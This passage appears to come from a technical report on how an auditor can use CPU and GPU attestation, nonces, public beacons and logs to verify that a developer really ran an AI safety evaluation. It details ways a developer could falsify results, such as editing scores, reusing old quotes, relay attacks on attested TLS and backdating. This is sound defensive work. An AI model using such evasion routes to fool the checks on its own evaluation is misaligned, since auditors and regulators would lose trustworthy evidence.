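Suppose the developer sends a quote, an event log and a results file reporting 12 unsafe answers out of 1,000. If the developer had changed the 12 to a 5 after the run, the quote would pass the first five steps but fail step 6, because the altered file's hash would not match the report data.

Most failures could also have an innocent explanation:

| Failed check | Possible innocent cause | Possible deception |
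|---|---|---|
| Format | The verifier's software is too old | The developer made up the file |
| Signature or certificates | Damage in transit, or a pre-production processor | The developer edited a field or signed with its own key |
| Revocation | The developer did not know of the revocation | The developer used a machine with a compromised key |
| Security version | An overdue update | The developer kept a flaw in order to exploit it |
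| Debug flag | A test setting left on by mistake | The developer read or changed the VM's memory |
| Measurements | A software update missing from the reference values | The developer ran a different model or grading program |
| Report data | The wrong copy of the results file | The developer edited the answers or reused a quote from another run |

Pre-production processors, like those in the EnclaveX tests, fail because Intel registers them with a separate test service.

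The auditor often cannot tell an honest mistake from a deception, and in both cases would reject the record and ask for another run. The auditor should count these repeats, because a developer who disliked its first score could deliberately send a faulty quote to get another run.

When a platform's security version is outdated, Intel's library can report that the signature is valid but that the platform needs patches, a different hardware configuration, or extra protection in the software. Intel lets verifiers apply their own rules to such cases. For example, a verifier could accept an outdated machine for a limited period after a new version comes out, or check that the machine has the fix for one particular flaw.

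These grace periods help data centres that have not yet updated all their machines. They are riskier when the operator is the adversary, because they give it time to use a newly public attack. The developer could also schedule its evaluation for the last day of the grace period. The auditor could prevent this by asking for the latest security version before the run begins, since one server is not hard to update.

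### Keeping the collateral current

The result of verification depends partly on the date of the collateral. An old revocation list does not include a certificate revoked last week, and an old version table may still list a flawed platform as up to date. Intel's collateral currently expires 30 days after download, according to Intel's enabling guide. The auditor should download the collateral directly instead of accepting a copy from the developer. Intel's signature prevents the developer from altering the copy, but the developer could still choose an old one.

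The verifier also needs a reliable clock to recognise expired collateral. For a verifier without one, Intel suggests comparing the sequence numbers of the revocation list and version table with known minimum values. This would also work for a verifier inside a confidential VM whose host could supply a false time.

The auditor may want to check a record again months after the run. A quote that passed in March could come back as out of date in September because Intel has since raised the required version. The auditor should keep the March collateral and result with the quote to show what was known at the time. The September result is still useful because, if the update fixed a serious flaw, the server probably already had that flaw in March, and the developer may have known about it before Intel did.

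Revocation has a similar weakness, because a vendor can revoke a certificate only after learning of a problem. A developer who had obtained a key from its own server would have no reason to tell Intel.

### Local checks and verification services

The auditor can verify a quote on an ordinary computer without TDX. Intel publishes its verification library as open source and provides an appraisal engine that compares the library's result with a written policy. AMD's *Platform Attestation Using VirTEE SNP* explains how to use open-source tools with AMD's quotes. Even with a local check, the auditor in the invented run still depends on the chip maker, the verification software and its own reference values.

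Intel's library can also run its checks inside another Intel enclave, so that a program can confirm the result came from Intel's verification code even if someone else controls the computer. The auditor has little need for this on its own computer. It would matter more if the developer ran the verifier, but the auditor would then need evidence about a second enclave on a machine the developer controlled.

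Verification services maintain collateral and support different quote formats so that the auditor doesn't have to. The options Intel lists include its own commercial service, Intel Trust Authority, as well as Microsoft Azure Attestation and Trustee, an open-source verifier that an organisation can run itself. A service examines the quote and typically returns a signed result, so the auditor checks the service's signature instead of the quote and the chip maker's certificates. The auditor then depends on the service's software, acceptance rules and signing key as well as on the chip maker.

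How much this matters depends on who runs the service. The auditor already has to trust Intel's root key, so using Intel's service means trusting more of Intel's software and staff, but no new company. A cloud provider's service is a weaker check when the same provider hosts the machine, because the provider then controls both the evidence and its appraisal. The developer keeps its server in its own building, so a cloud provider could serve as an independent third party, provided it had no stake in the model's release.

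It also matters who sends the quote to the service. *RFC 9334* describes a passport model, in which the attester obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party, and a background-check model, in which the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. The passport model would let the developer try several services or policies and show the auditor only a favourable result. The auditor should ask for the original quote and either check it locally or submit it to a service under its own policy. For a single evaluation, a local check is probably better, because the auditor has to prepare the reference values either way.

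### What a valid quote establishes

A quote that passes every check shows that its fields were signed with a private key that the vendor certified for a chip. On Intel hardware, that key instead certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the fields.

The auditor wants to conclude that the approved evaluation software ran in a protected VM on the developer's server. For that, the hardware must still control the signing key, and the firmware and enclaves that use the key must sign only measurements that the hardware actually took. The VM must also have stayed isolated throughout the 1,000 prompts. The auditor infers all this from how the chip protects its keys and memory and from the vendor's record of finding and fixing flaws, since the signature does not prove it.

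Intel says that after successful verification a remote party "can be sure" that a VM is running with TDX protections on a trusted platform. Bicakci is more cautious and says the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, the freshness of the reference manifest and trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. Bicakci's wording suits the invented run better, because someone who had extracted the attestation key could sign any 632 bytes, including the approved measurements and a results hash of their choice, and the quote would pass all six steps.

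Intel's statement that the VM "is running" also assumes that the quote is recent. Neither Intel's quote nor AMD's has a date field, so the auditor needs a nonce to rule out an old quote.

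## Nonces and the dating of a run

In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways for a verifier to tell whether evidence is recent: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers.

### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

| Method | What the server puts in the signed evidence | Clocks | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The current time | The server needs an accurate clock that nobody can tamper with and that agrees with the verifier's | Compare the time with its own clock |
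| Nonce | An unpredictable value from the verifier | Only the verifier needs one | Issue a new value for each quote and remember it until the answer arrives |
| Epoch identifier | The latest value from a distributor that sends everyone the same value at intervals | The distributor needs one | Keep the most recent values and reject older ones |

Timestamps need the fewest messages, because the server can send its evidence without waiting for a request. They do not suit the invented run, because the developer is the host and could set the VM's clock forward by six months. Some recent Intel and AMD processors give a VM a counter that the host cannot change, but it measures elapsed time, not the date. For a clock that runs steadily but shows the wrong time, Birkholz and colleagues suggest using one exchange with a nonce to establish the difference between the two clocks, after which messages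 can use timestamps.

Epoch identifiers suit an organisation with thousands of servers, because the verifier does not have to keep a separate nonce for each one. However, they date a quote less precisely. A message may be in transit when the value changes, so a verifier will usually accept the previous value too. If the distributor sends a new value every five minutes, a quote could be almost ten minutes old and still pass, and an attacker could present the same quote several times during that period. The IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), a draft format for such values, draws on experience with time-stamping authorities, which sign a hash together with the current time.

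For a single evaluation, the auditor should use a nonce, because it has reason to trust only its own clock. If it used a verification service, either the auditor or the service could choose the nonce. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft on attestation in certificate requests, leaves this choice open. In one arrangement, the relying party (here, the auditor) creates the nonce and gives it to the verifier (the service). In another, the verifier copies the nonce from the evidence into its signed result, and the relying party checks it there. In either case, the auditor should create the nonce itself so that it doesn't rely on the service to reject old ones.

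### The challenge and the response

Suppose the auditor checks quotes on its own computer. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The auditor's verifier draws 256 random bits, records the time, and sends these bits to the server as the nonce.
2. The evaluation program in the confidential VM generates a key pair. It calculates H(nonce || public key) and places the result in the report-data field.
3. The server's hardware signs the quote, and the server returns the quote with the public key.
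4. The verifier records the time of arrival and checks the quote. It then recalculates H(nonce || public key) from its own copy of the nonce and the public key it received, and compares the result with the report data.
5. The verifier marks the nonce as used and refuses any later quote that contains it.

A SHA-256 hash fills half of the report-data field, so a hash of the results file would also fit. The nonce should have a fixed length. Otherwise, the same string of bytes could be read as either a short nonce and a long key or a long nonce and a short key.

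Including the public key lets the verifier authenticate messages that arrive after the quote. If the approved program generated the key pair and never reveals the private key, any message with a valid signature under that key came from the program. The developer could not substitute its own key, because the hash would no longer match.

A developer who wanted to use an old quote would have had to guess the nonce in advance. The probability of guessing 256 random bits in one attempt is 2^-256, or about 1 in 10^77. Preparing n quotes with different guesses would raise the probability to n/2^256, which is about 3 in 10^59 for a billion quotes a second over a century. The developer could also wait for the nonce and then search for a public key that gives the same hash as one of the old quotes. Each key tried would succeed with the same probability of n/2^256.

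These figures depend on the verifier's random numbers being unpredictable. If the verifier built its nonce from the time in seconds, a given day would have only 86,400 possible values. A server that produced one quote a second could prepare a quote for every value in 24 hours.

Shorter nonces are also safe if they are random. Microsoft's documentation for an AI-agent toolkit specifies a 16-byte nonce, so a single guess has a 2^-128 chance of being right. When a caller asks for fresh evidence, the toolkit also bypasses its cache of earlier results. A new nonce would be useless if the verifier returned an old result from a cache.

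### A fresh quote about an old run

If the verifier issued the nonce at 14:00:00 on 14 September and received a valid quote at 14:00:03, the hardware signed the quote within those three seconds. The auditor cannot tell from this when the 1,000 prompts ran.

The developer could have run the evaluation in March and left the VM on for six months, with the finished results in its memory. In September, the program would receive the nonce, combine it with its public key, and request a quote. The nonce, measurements and results hash would all be correct. If the evaluation program could read an old results file from a disk, the developer could carry out the same deception without keeping the VM on.

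Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the values in a piece of evidence may be much older than the signature, and write that the signer is responsible for ensuring that the values are still correct. A nonce also applies to the evidence as a whole, so a verifier cannot use it to date values separately. In the invented run, the evaluation program has to ensure that the values are still correct, and the auditor can read its code.

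### Narrowing the interval

The auditor can date the run itself by sending the nonce before the first prompt and requiring a commitment after the last one. A commitment is a hash that fixes the results without revealing them. One possible timetable is:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The auditor issues the nonce |
| 14:00:03 | The auditor receives the first quote, which contains H(nonce \|\| public key) |
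| 14:00:10 | The program starts the first prompt |
| 14:20:10 | The program finishes the last prompt and calculates H(nonce \|\| results file) |
| 14:20:15 | The auditor receives a second quote, which contains this hash |

The program could not have calculated the second hash before 14:00:00, because it did not have the nonce. It must have finished by 14:20:15, when the auditor received the quote. To conclude that the prompts also ran in this interval, the auditor has to confirm from the source code that the program waits for the nonce before it starts and cannot import earlier answers.

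The program could save about a second by signing the commitment with its private key instead of getting a second quote. But the second quote also contains the current run-time registers and security version, which justify the extra time in a twenty-minute run.

The interval here is 20 minutes and 15 seconds and the run takes 20 minutes, so the server had no time for a second attempt. If the developer had taken three hours to reply, the same server could have completed nearly nine runs, and the developer could have reported only the best. The auditor should therefore measure the server's speed in advance and set a deadline, although a deadline does not rule out parallel runs on other servers.

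If the auditor supplies the prompts, it can also keep them secret until the first quote arrives. The developer then could not have prepared answers in March to prompts it first saw in September, even if the evaluation program had a flaw. But the prompts lose this value after one use, because the developer may have seen them.

For a closer check, the auditor could send the prompts in ten batches of 100, each with a new nonce. After batch i, the program would calculate

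c_i = H(c_(i-1) || nonce_i || answers_i)

and send the result to the auditor before receiving the next batch. At two minutes a batch, the auditor could date each set of answers to within little more than two minutes. It would also notice if the developer paused the VM for an hour halfway through. The program would need a key or a quote to authenticate each value, since anyone who had the answers could calculate the hash.

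### What a later reader can conclude

Suppose a regulator reads the record a year later. The record contains the nonce, both quotes and the auditor's note that it issued the nonce on 14 September. The regulator can repeat every calculation, but it did not choose the nonce or see the auditor send it.

A nonce is 32 bytes that don't show who chose them or when. The developer could have chosen them in March, and the auditor could have agreed to say that it issued them in September. The quotes would be equally valid. The auditor could sign and date the nonce, but the regulator would then be relying on the auditor's honesty. A private nonce therefore provides no date for a reader who cannot rule out collusion between the developer and the auditor.

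Public randomness can establish the earliest time at which a quote could have been produced. A randomness beacon publishes an unpredictable value at fixed times and keeps the old values available. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Another, drand, is a network of organisations that jointly produce a new value every few seconds, and no small group of them can predict the next one. The evaluation program could put H(beacon value || nonce || public key) in the report-data field. If the beacon published its value at 14:00 on 14 September, nobody could have produced the quote before that time without knowing the value in advance. A cautious auditor could combine values from two beacons, so that the developer would need to know both in advance.

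The beacon prevents the developer from passing off an old quote as new, but it does not prevent backdating. If the developer released its model on 20 September and did not test it until 1 October, it could put the beacon value from 14 September into the quote and claim that the test preceded the release. The value would be genuine, but it would show only that the quote was made no earlier than 14 September, which is consistent with the false claim.

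The regulator therefore also needs a latest possible date for the run, which a public append-only log can provide. The developer or auditor submits a hash of the complete record, so the answers stay private. The log combines the hashes of all its entries in a tree, like the one used to check the model's weights on disk, and publishes the root at regular intervals. Changing or removing an old entry would change the root. To show that a record is in a log of about a million entries, the log's operator supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, from which anyone can recalculate the root. Browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

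If a root that the log published at 14:30 on 14 September includes the record, the record existed by then. A developer that tested on 1 October could not have produced that entry. Together, the beacon and the log show that the final quote dates from a particular half-hour. The regulator does not have to trust the auditor or the developer for this, but it still has to trust that the attestation key is safe and that the measured program ran the prompts after it received the beacon value.

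The operator of a log or beacon could also be dishonest. A log operator could backdate a root or show the regulator a different list from the one it shows everyone else. The usual remedy is for independent witnesses to store a copy of each root as it appears, so that the regulator can compare the copies. The regulator could also keep its own copies at almost no expense.

A beacon should supplement the auditor's nonce rather than replace it. Anyone can download a public value, so the developer could start a new run every minute without telling the auditor. With a private nonce, the auditor at least knows that it asked for a run and when the answer was due.

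### Relay attacks

A nonce does not stop the developer from taking its quotes from one server and running the prompts on another. Suppose server A runs the approved evaluation program in a confidential VM, and server B has no protection. The auditor connects to B, believing it is A, and sends a nonce. B forwards the nonce to A, receives a fresh quote, and passes it to the auditor. The quote satisfies every check if the report data contains only the nonce. The auditor then sends its secret prompts to B, where the developer can read them and edit the answers.

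In a relay attack, the attacker can keep forwarding requests to the real service, so everything appears to work normally (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*).

The defence is channel binding, which links the quote to the connection that carries it. The public key in H(nonce || public key) supplies part of this link. If the auditor encrypts its prompts with that key, B can forward them but not read them, as long as the private key never leaves the confidential VM on A.

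Most systems use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the internet's standard encryption protocol, rather than a custom one. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. The two sides then encrypt application data, such as the prompts, with keys derived from the handshake. Attested TLS adds a quote, which the server can create before, during or after the handshake.

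### The 2026 findings on attested TLS

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have examined these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client can then learn that a server runs the expected software, but not that it is the server the client meant to reach, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server.

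Evidence can be fresh without being bound to a particular connection. In slides for an IETF meeting in November 2025, Sardar (2025) showed that the draft's evidence was fresh and intact but was not bound to any of the three connection secrets he tested. A design that created its evidence before the handshake failed on freshness as well as binding.

The main paper on relay attacks is *Intra-handshake.fail*, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, which the European security conference ESORICS accepted for 2026. It tests seven ways to bind a quote to a TLS connection during the handshake, using random values from the client, the server's public key, a value derived from the early part of the handshake, and combinations of these. None prevented relay attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) summarise these results in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

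One of the seven combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key, as the challenge described above does. An attacker who has a copy of the server's private TLS key can pose as the server and use a quote that the real server has just produced. Sardar (2026) attributes this weakness to binding evidence to a server that the client has not yet authenticated. The keys that will protect the application data do not exist when the server sends its quote, so the quote cannot include anything derived from them.

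Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get the private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines, argues that a leak would require a physical attack if certain assumptions about the TEE hold. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say the attacks work without physical access, and list other ways a key could become known, including weak random numbers, faulty software and a copied or restored VM. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success.

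The developer in the invented run has physical access and supplies the software, so either route might be open to it. The remedy in *TEE Anchor* would not help much, because it shows that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation that can keep physical attackers out, and here the organisation is the suspected attacker.

The affected software includes Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, several packages from Privasys and, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. The vulnerability entered the public CVE catalogue in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware attacks on TEEs and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Those scores are a poor guide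 for the auditor because attacks that require physical access score lower, and the developer already has that access.

Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. That month, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Cocos AI had accepted the findings, and Oina and Miladinovic reported on the company's behalf in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that a new version binds the evidence to the keys that encrypt the handshake. This binding is weaker than one to the keys for application data.

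Cocos AI also published two more serious advisories in August. One concerned a simpler mistake. Its verifier for AMD machines could accept evidence with empty or missing report data, and a binding formula gives no protection if the verifier doesn't compare the result.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the research but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. Anjuna has an interest here, since it sells confidential-computing software and says its own design already reflects the fix. Its objection is still correct, because the researchers broke particular ways of attaching a quote to a connection and did not forge a quote or extract a key from a chip.

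### The IETF's response

The IETF has a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to standardise attestation over TLS. An early version of its charter called for fresh evidence on each connection and for formal analysis while the specification was being written. In November 2025, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT* records, the area director Paul Wouters said that nothing was excluded at that point. The draft that Sardar had analysed was withdrawn in July 2026, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's group on attestation archived its implementation in the same week. Under a successor draft, attestation would still take place during the handshake, and again afterwards. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that the later attestation makes the earlier one unnecessary.

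Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose to attest only after the handshake. By then, both ends of the connection share a secret from which TLS can derive, or export, further values. The relying party sends a request that contains the verifier's nonce, and each end uses the request and the shared secret to derive the same 32-byte value. The server then places this in its quote:

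Hash(public key || exported value)

The relying party calculates the hash itself and compares it with the value in the quote. In the two-server example, the auditor shares one secret with B, and B shares a different secret with A. A's quote would contain a value derived from the second secret, but the auditor would expect one derived from the first. The comparison would therefore fail even if B had a copy of A's private TLS key.

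The defence depends on how A obtains its quotes. If the developer could log in to A and request a quote over any value, it could insert the value the auditor expected. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues therefore require that only signed code be able to request evidence. They also require that the TLS software run inside the confidential VM, that the platform measure this software, and that the private key stay in the VM. A quote is valid only for the moment the server produces it, so the relying party has to repeat the exchange during a long connection.

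This proposal is an individual draft from November 2026, and the working group had not adopted it. Sardar is an author of both the criticism and the proposed replacement, and said in an abstract for a 2026 talk that the formal analysis of the replacement was still under way. Gu and colleagues offer another approach, TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary key for the handshake came from inside the confidential VM. TLSLatch holds back the client's data until the check succeeds, and works with existing applications and TLS libraries.

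If the auditor in the invented run only needs a results file, the evaluation program can put a hash of the file in the quote, and it does not matter how the file arrives. Channel binding matters when the auditor sends secret prompts or reads answers over a live connection. It shows that the connection ends in a VM with the approved measurements, but not which server the VM is on. To learn that, the auditor has to check the platform identifier in the quote.

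## Evidence from GPUs and its link to the CPU

The quotes described so far come from the CPU, but the eight GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic that produces an answer. Each GPU has its own processors, firmware and memory, and a TDX or SEV-SNP quote measures none of them. The quote identifies the driver and evaluation program in the confidential VM, which send work to the GPUs and accept whatever results they return.

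The developer controls everything in between. It could load altered firmware onto a GPU, or replace the GPU with a device that imitates one and returns edited answers. It could also use genuine GPUs and change the data on PCIe, the connection between them and the CPU. The CPU's measurements would still be correct in all three cases. The auditor therefore needs evidence from each GPU and a reason to believe those GPUs did the VM's work.

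Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU sold that could produce attestation evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the most detailed outside account of the design.

### The GPU's signed report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a device identity key into the GPU's fuses, where only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware. The GPU then combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and certifies this key with the device identity key. Verification goes as follows:

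1. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It checks the chain of signatures and asks Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It sends the GPU a 32-byte nonce and requests a report. The GPU signs the report and nonce with its attestation key.
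4. It checks the signature and reads the report, which contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
5. It downloads Nvidia's reference integrity manifests for those versions and compares each record with the values they list.

Nvidia certifies the key and supplies the reference values. The auditor could not calculate the firmware values independently, because Nvidia does not publish the firmware's source code. If the verifier runs inside the VM, its requests to Nvidia pass through the developer's host, which can block them. If the host does block them, the verifier should reject the GPU instead of skipping the revocation check.

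The GPU's attestation report covers firmware and configuration. It does not identify the 140 gigabytes of weights or the 1,000 prompts, so the auditor still needs the VM's measurements for those.

### The encrypted path and what researchers could inspect

A confidential VM normally blocks devices from its private memory, so Nvidia's driver passes data through bounce buffers, areas of shared memory that the host can also read. The driver and GPU first agree on a secret through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different types of traffic.

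To load the weights, software in the VM encrypts them in private memory and copies the encrypted data to a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks an authentication tag to detect any alteration, and decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's white paper on the design, explains that the VM and the GPU also count messages, so a recorded message fails if the host resends it.

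Data is unencrypted inside the GPU, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing it. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in an H100's control-register space. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 positions (0.02%) in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 positions do. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory. Such an attack would probably destroy the GPU, but the developer in the invented run owns eight, so losing one might not be a deterrent.

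The researchers could modify Nvidia's open-source kernel drivers, record their traffic and examine the shared memory. They could not inspect the GPU's firmware, so they had to infer the roles of its internal processors from patents and intercepted messages. Nvidia named one processor as performing attestation in a talk and a different one in its patents. All tests used an AMD CPU with a single H100, because the platform did not support multiple GPUs in confidential mode.

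The researchers found weaknesses in the control traffic. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's system processor but leaves the queue positions readable and writable by the host. A hostile host might use these to reorder, repeat or omit commands. The signals confirming that GPU memory has been wiped are also unprotected. They reported the problems to Nvidia but did not demonstrate an attack that changed the result of a computation.

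The biggest gap concerns CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on GPUs, which handles the weights, prompts and answers. Part of CUDA's driver software is closed source, so the study rates the protection of data sent through CUDA as unknown and offers only "reasoned speculation" about how it works. The auditor therefore relies mainly on Nvidia's claim that the host cannot alter an answer on its way back to the VM.

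### One quote and eight GPU reports

Nvidia runs a remote attestation service that checks a GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a workflow in which an agent in the VM sends the combined evidence to a key broker. The broker releases the key to an encrypted model only if the evidence passes.

The auditor in the invented run could instead extend the earlier challenge to cover all eight GPUs:

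1. The auditor sends a nonce to the evaluation program.
2. The program requests a report from each GPU, using the same nonce.
3. It checks the reports and calculates G = H(report 1 || report 2 || ... || report 8).
4. It puts H(nonce || public key || G) in the report-data field and requests a CPU quote.
5. The auditor verifies the quote and the eight reports, recalculates the hash, and confirms that the reports come from eight different devices.

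Without the last check, the developer could protect one GPU and submit its report eight times. Nvidia supports only configurations in which every GPU on the host is in confidential mode and belongs to the same VM, but the auditor should still count the GPUs.

The links in this evidence differ in what supports them:

| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Each report comes from a genuine GPU with approved firmware | Nvidia's signatures and manifests |
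| The VM started with the approved software | The CPU's signature and measurements |
| The VM's software selected these eight reports | The hash in the report-data field |
| Nobody altered the data on PCIe | Authenticated encryption |
| The VM is using the GPUs that signed the reports | The driver in the VM |
| The answers came from those GPUs | The evaluation program in the VM |

The last two links depend on software. A GPU's report does not identify the VM that is using it, and the CPU does not check GPU reports before signing a quote that contains their hash. The driver must ensure that its encrypted session ends at a GPU whose report passed. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after successful attestation, but according to Gu and colleagues, the user then switches the GPU to its ready state. The approved software must therefore make that switch only after all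 eight reports pass.

If the measured software does these things, the CPU quote supports the software links as well. The GPU evidence then depends on the CPU evidence. TEE.fail (2025) showed that a developer who could forge a CPU quote could attach genuine reports from GPUs elsewhere. The auditor also can't read the source code of the driver's closed part, although it can check the hash.

### What device-assignment standards add

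Three standards are meant to move some of this work from the driver to the hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential VM accepts a PCIe device into its protected area. SPDM authenticates the device and delivers its measurements, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link.

Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Once the VM has accepted a GPU, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly, without bounce buffers. On Intel machines, the TDX module manages this access and a hardware unit blocks devices that the VM has not accepted. The auditor would then rely on the TDX module and the hardware, which the auditor already trusts for the CPU quote, to connect a particular GPU to a particular VM. The VM would still make the final decision to accept the GPU, so the auditor would still need to know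 that the VM's software rejected unapproved GPUs.

These standards are not yet a practical option for the invented run. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, can use TDISP instead of bounce buffers if the CPU, firmware and driver also support it. Gu and colleagues found in the notes for a later Nvidia driver that both generations still used bounce buffers. Linux gained initial support for device authentication and link encryption in February 2026, with more planned for later releases. In June 2026, support had not yet shipped on the Intel and Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

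### From one GPU to eight, and to many servers

Published accounts differ on whether confidential computing works with more than one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, states that current implementations do not support multi-GPU workloads. Nvidia's documentation from the same year describes a protected system with up to eight Blackwell GPUs.

The April paper is out of date on this point. Its claim comes from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, who expected Nvidia to add support in its next generation. The first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. Nvidia then introduced Protected PCIe, a mode in which one VM controls all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. The August 2025 white paper already describes this mode.

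Blackwell support arrived in stages. The same white paper describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM, but a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, said the feature was still waiting for a driver release. A user later confirmed that it worked. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list multi-GPU support for the B200 in version 1.0.0 and for the B300 in version 1.1.0. Asad and Grunseid independently ran models across eight B200s in confidential mode.

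| Hardware | GPUs in one protected system | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard confidential mode | 1 | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted |
| B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, according to Nvidia | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |

The third column matters when the operator is the adversary. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Nvidia left this traffic unencrypted in Protected PCIe for speed. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who could intercept it, as the developer might, could read or change it.

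The invented model needs at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model would fit on one, with around 43 gigabytes left for its working data. The auditor could therefore ask for Blackwell GPUs and, if speed were unimportant, for a run on only one, so that no results had to cross NVLink.

Most of the evidence for larger systems comes from Nvidia itself. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, forms a single security domain. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. Version 1.1.0 of Nvidia's container software does not list the NVL72 as a supported system.

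A confidential computation can span several servers, but each has its own VM and produces its own evidence. A training run on 1,024 GPUs, with eight in each server, would involve 128 CPU quotes and 1,024 GPU reports. The applications also have to secure the network between the servers, because Nvidia's container design does not cover it. They could use attested TLS, but it has the binding problems described earlier. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode also blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends.

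*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is therefore still right that attesting a full frontier training run is much harder than attesting a bounded test. Some proposals avoid the problem by recomputing samples of the training instead of attesting every GPU.

Accelerators from makers other than Nvidia have received less attention. Gu and colleagues review earlier designs for Arm systems and for two other types of AI chip, intelligence processing units and neural processing units, but present them as research. One early GPU design, Graviton, required changes to the GPU's command processor, and its designers could evaluate it only by emulation. Another, HIX, did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. An auditor who wanted GPU evidence from a widely documented commercial product would probably have to ask the developer to use Nvidia hardware.

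### The cost in speed

Nvidia reported in 2026 that confidential inference reached up to 98% of unprotected performance. The test used Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on B300 GPUs with Intel TDX. In Nvidia's table of 14 workloads, throughput, measured in tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss was 3.9%, so 96% would be a more typical figure than 98%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from wider use of the technology, but their benchmark is independent of Nvidia. They ran each workload on the same server with confidential mode on and off:

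| Model and workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, compressed, patched software | 1 B200 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% more time per step |
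| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% more time per step |

The inference rows show lost throughput. The first two of these rows are the most reliable because they come from five repeats in each mode, while single runs varied by about two percentage points.

The two sets of results agree fairly well for tuned software. The much larger loss for Qwen3-8B occurred because confidential mode made the GPU wait while the CPU read back each new token. A patch that moves this work to a separate thread removes most of the delay, and Nvidia's test used software with such a patch. Nvidia's 98% figure is therefore plausible for a well-configured server but a poor prediction for an ordinary installation.

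Each instruction to start work on a GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, generating a token for each of eight simultaneous requests involved about 185 of these instructions, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Grouping the instructions reduces this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds a further delay, which software can reduce but not remove. This affects short answers most, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and have few later steps over which to spread the delay.

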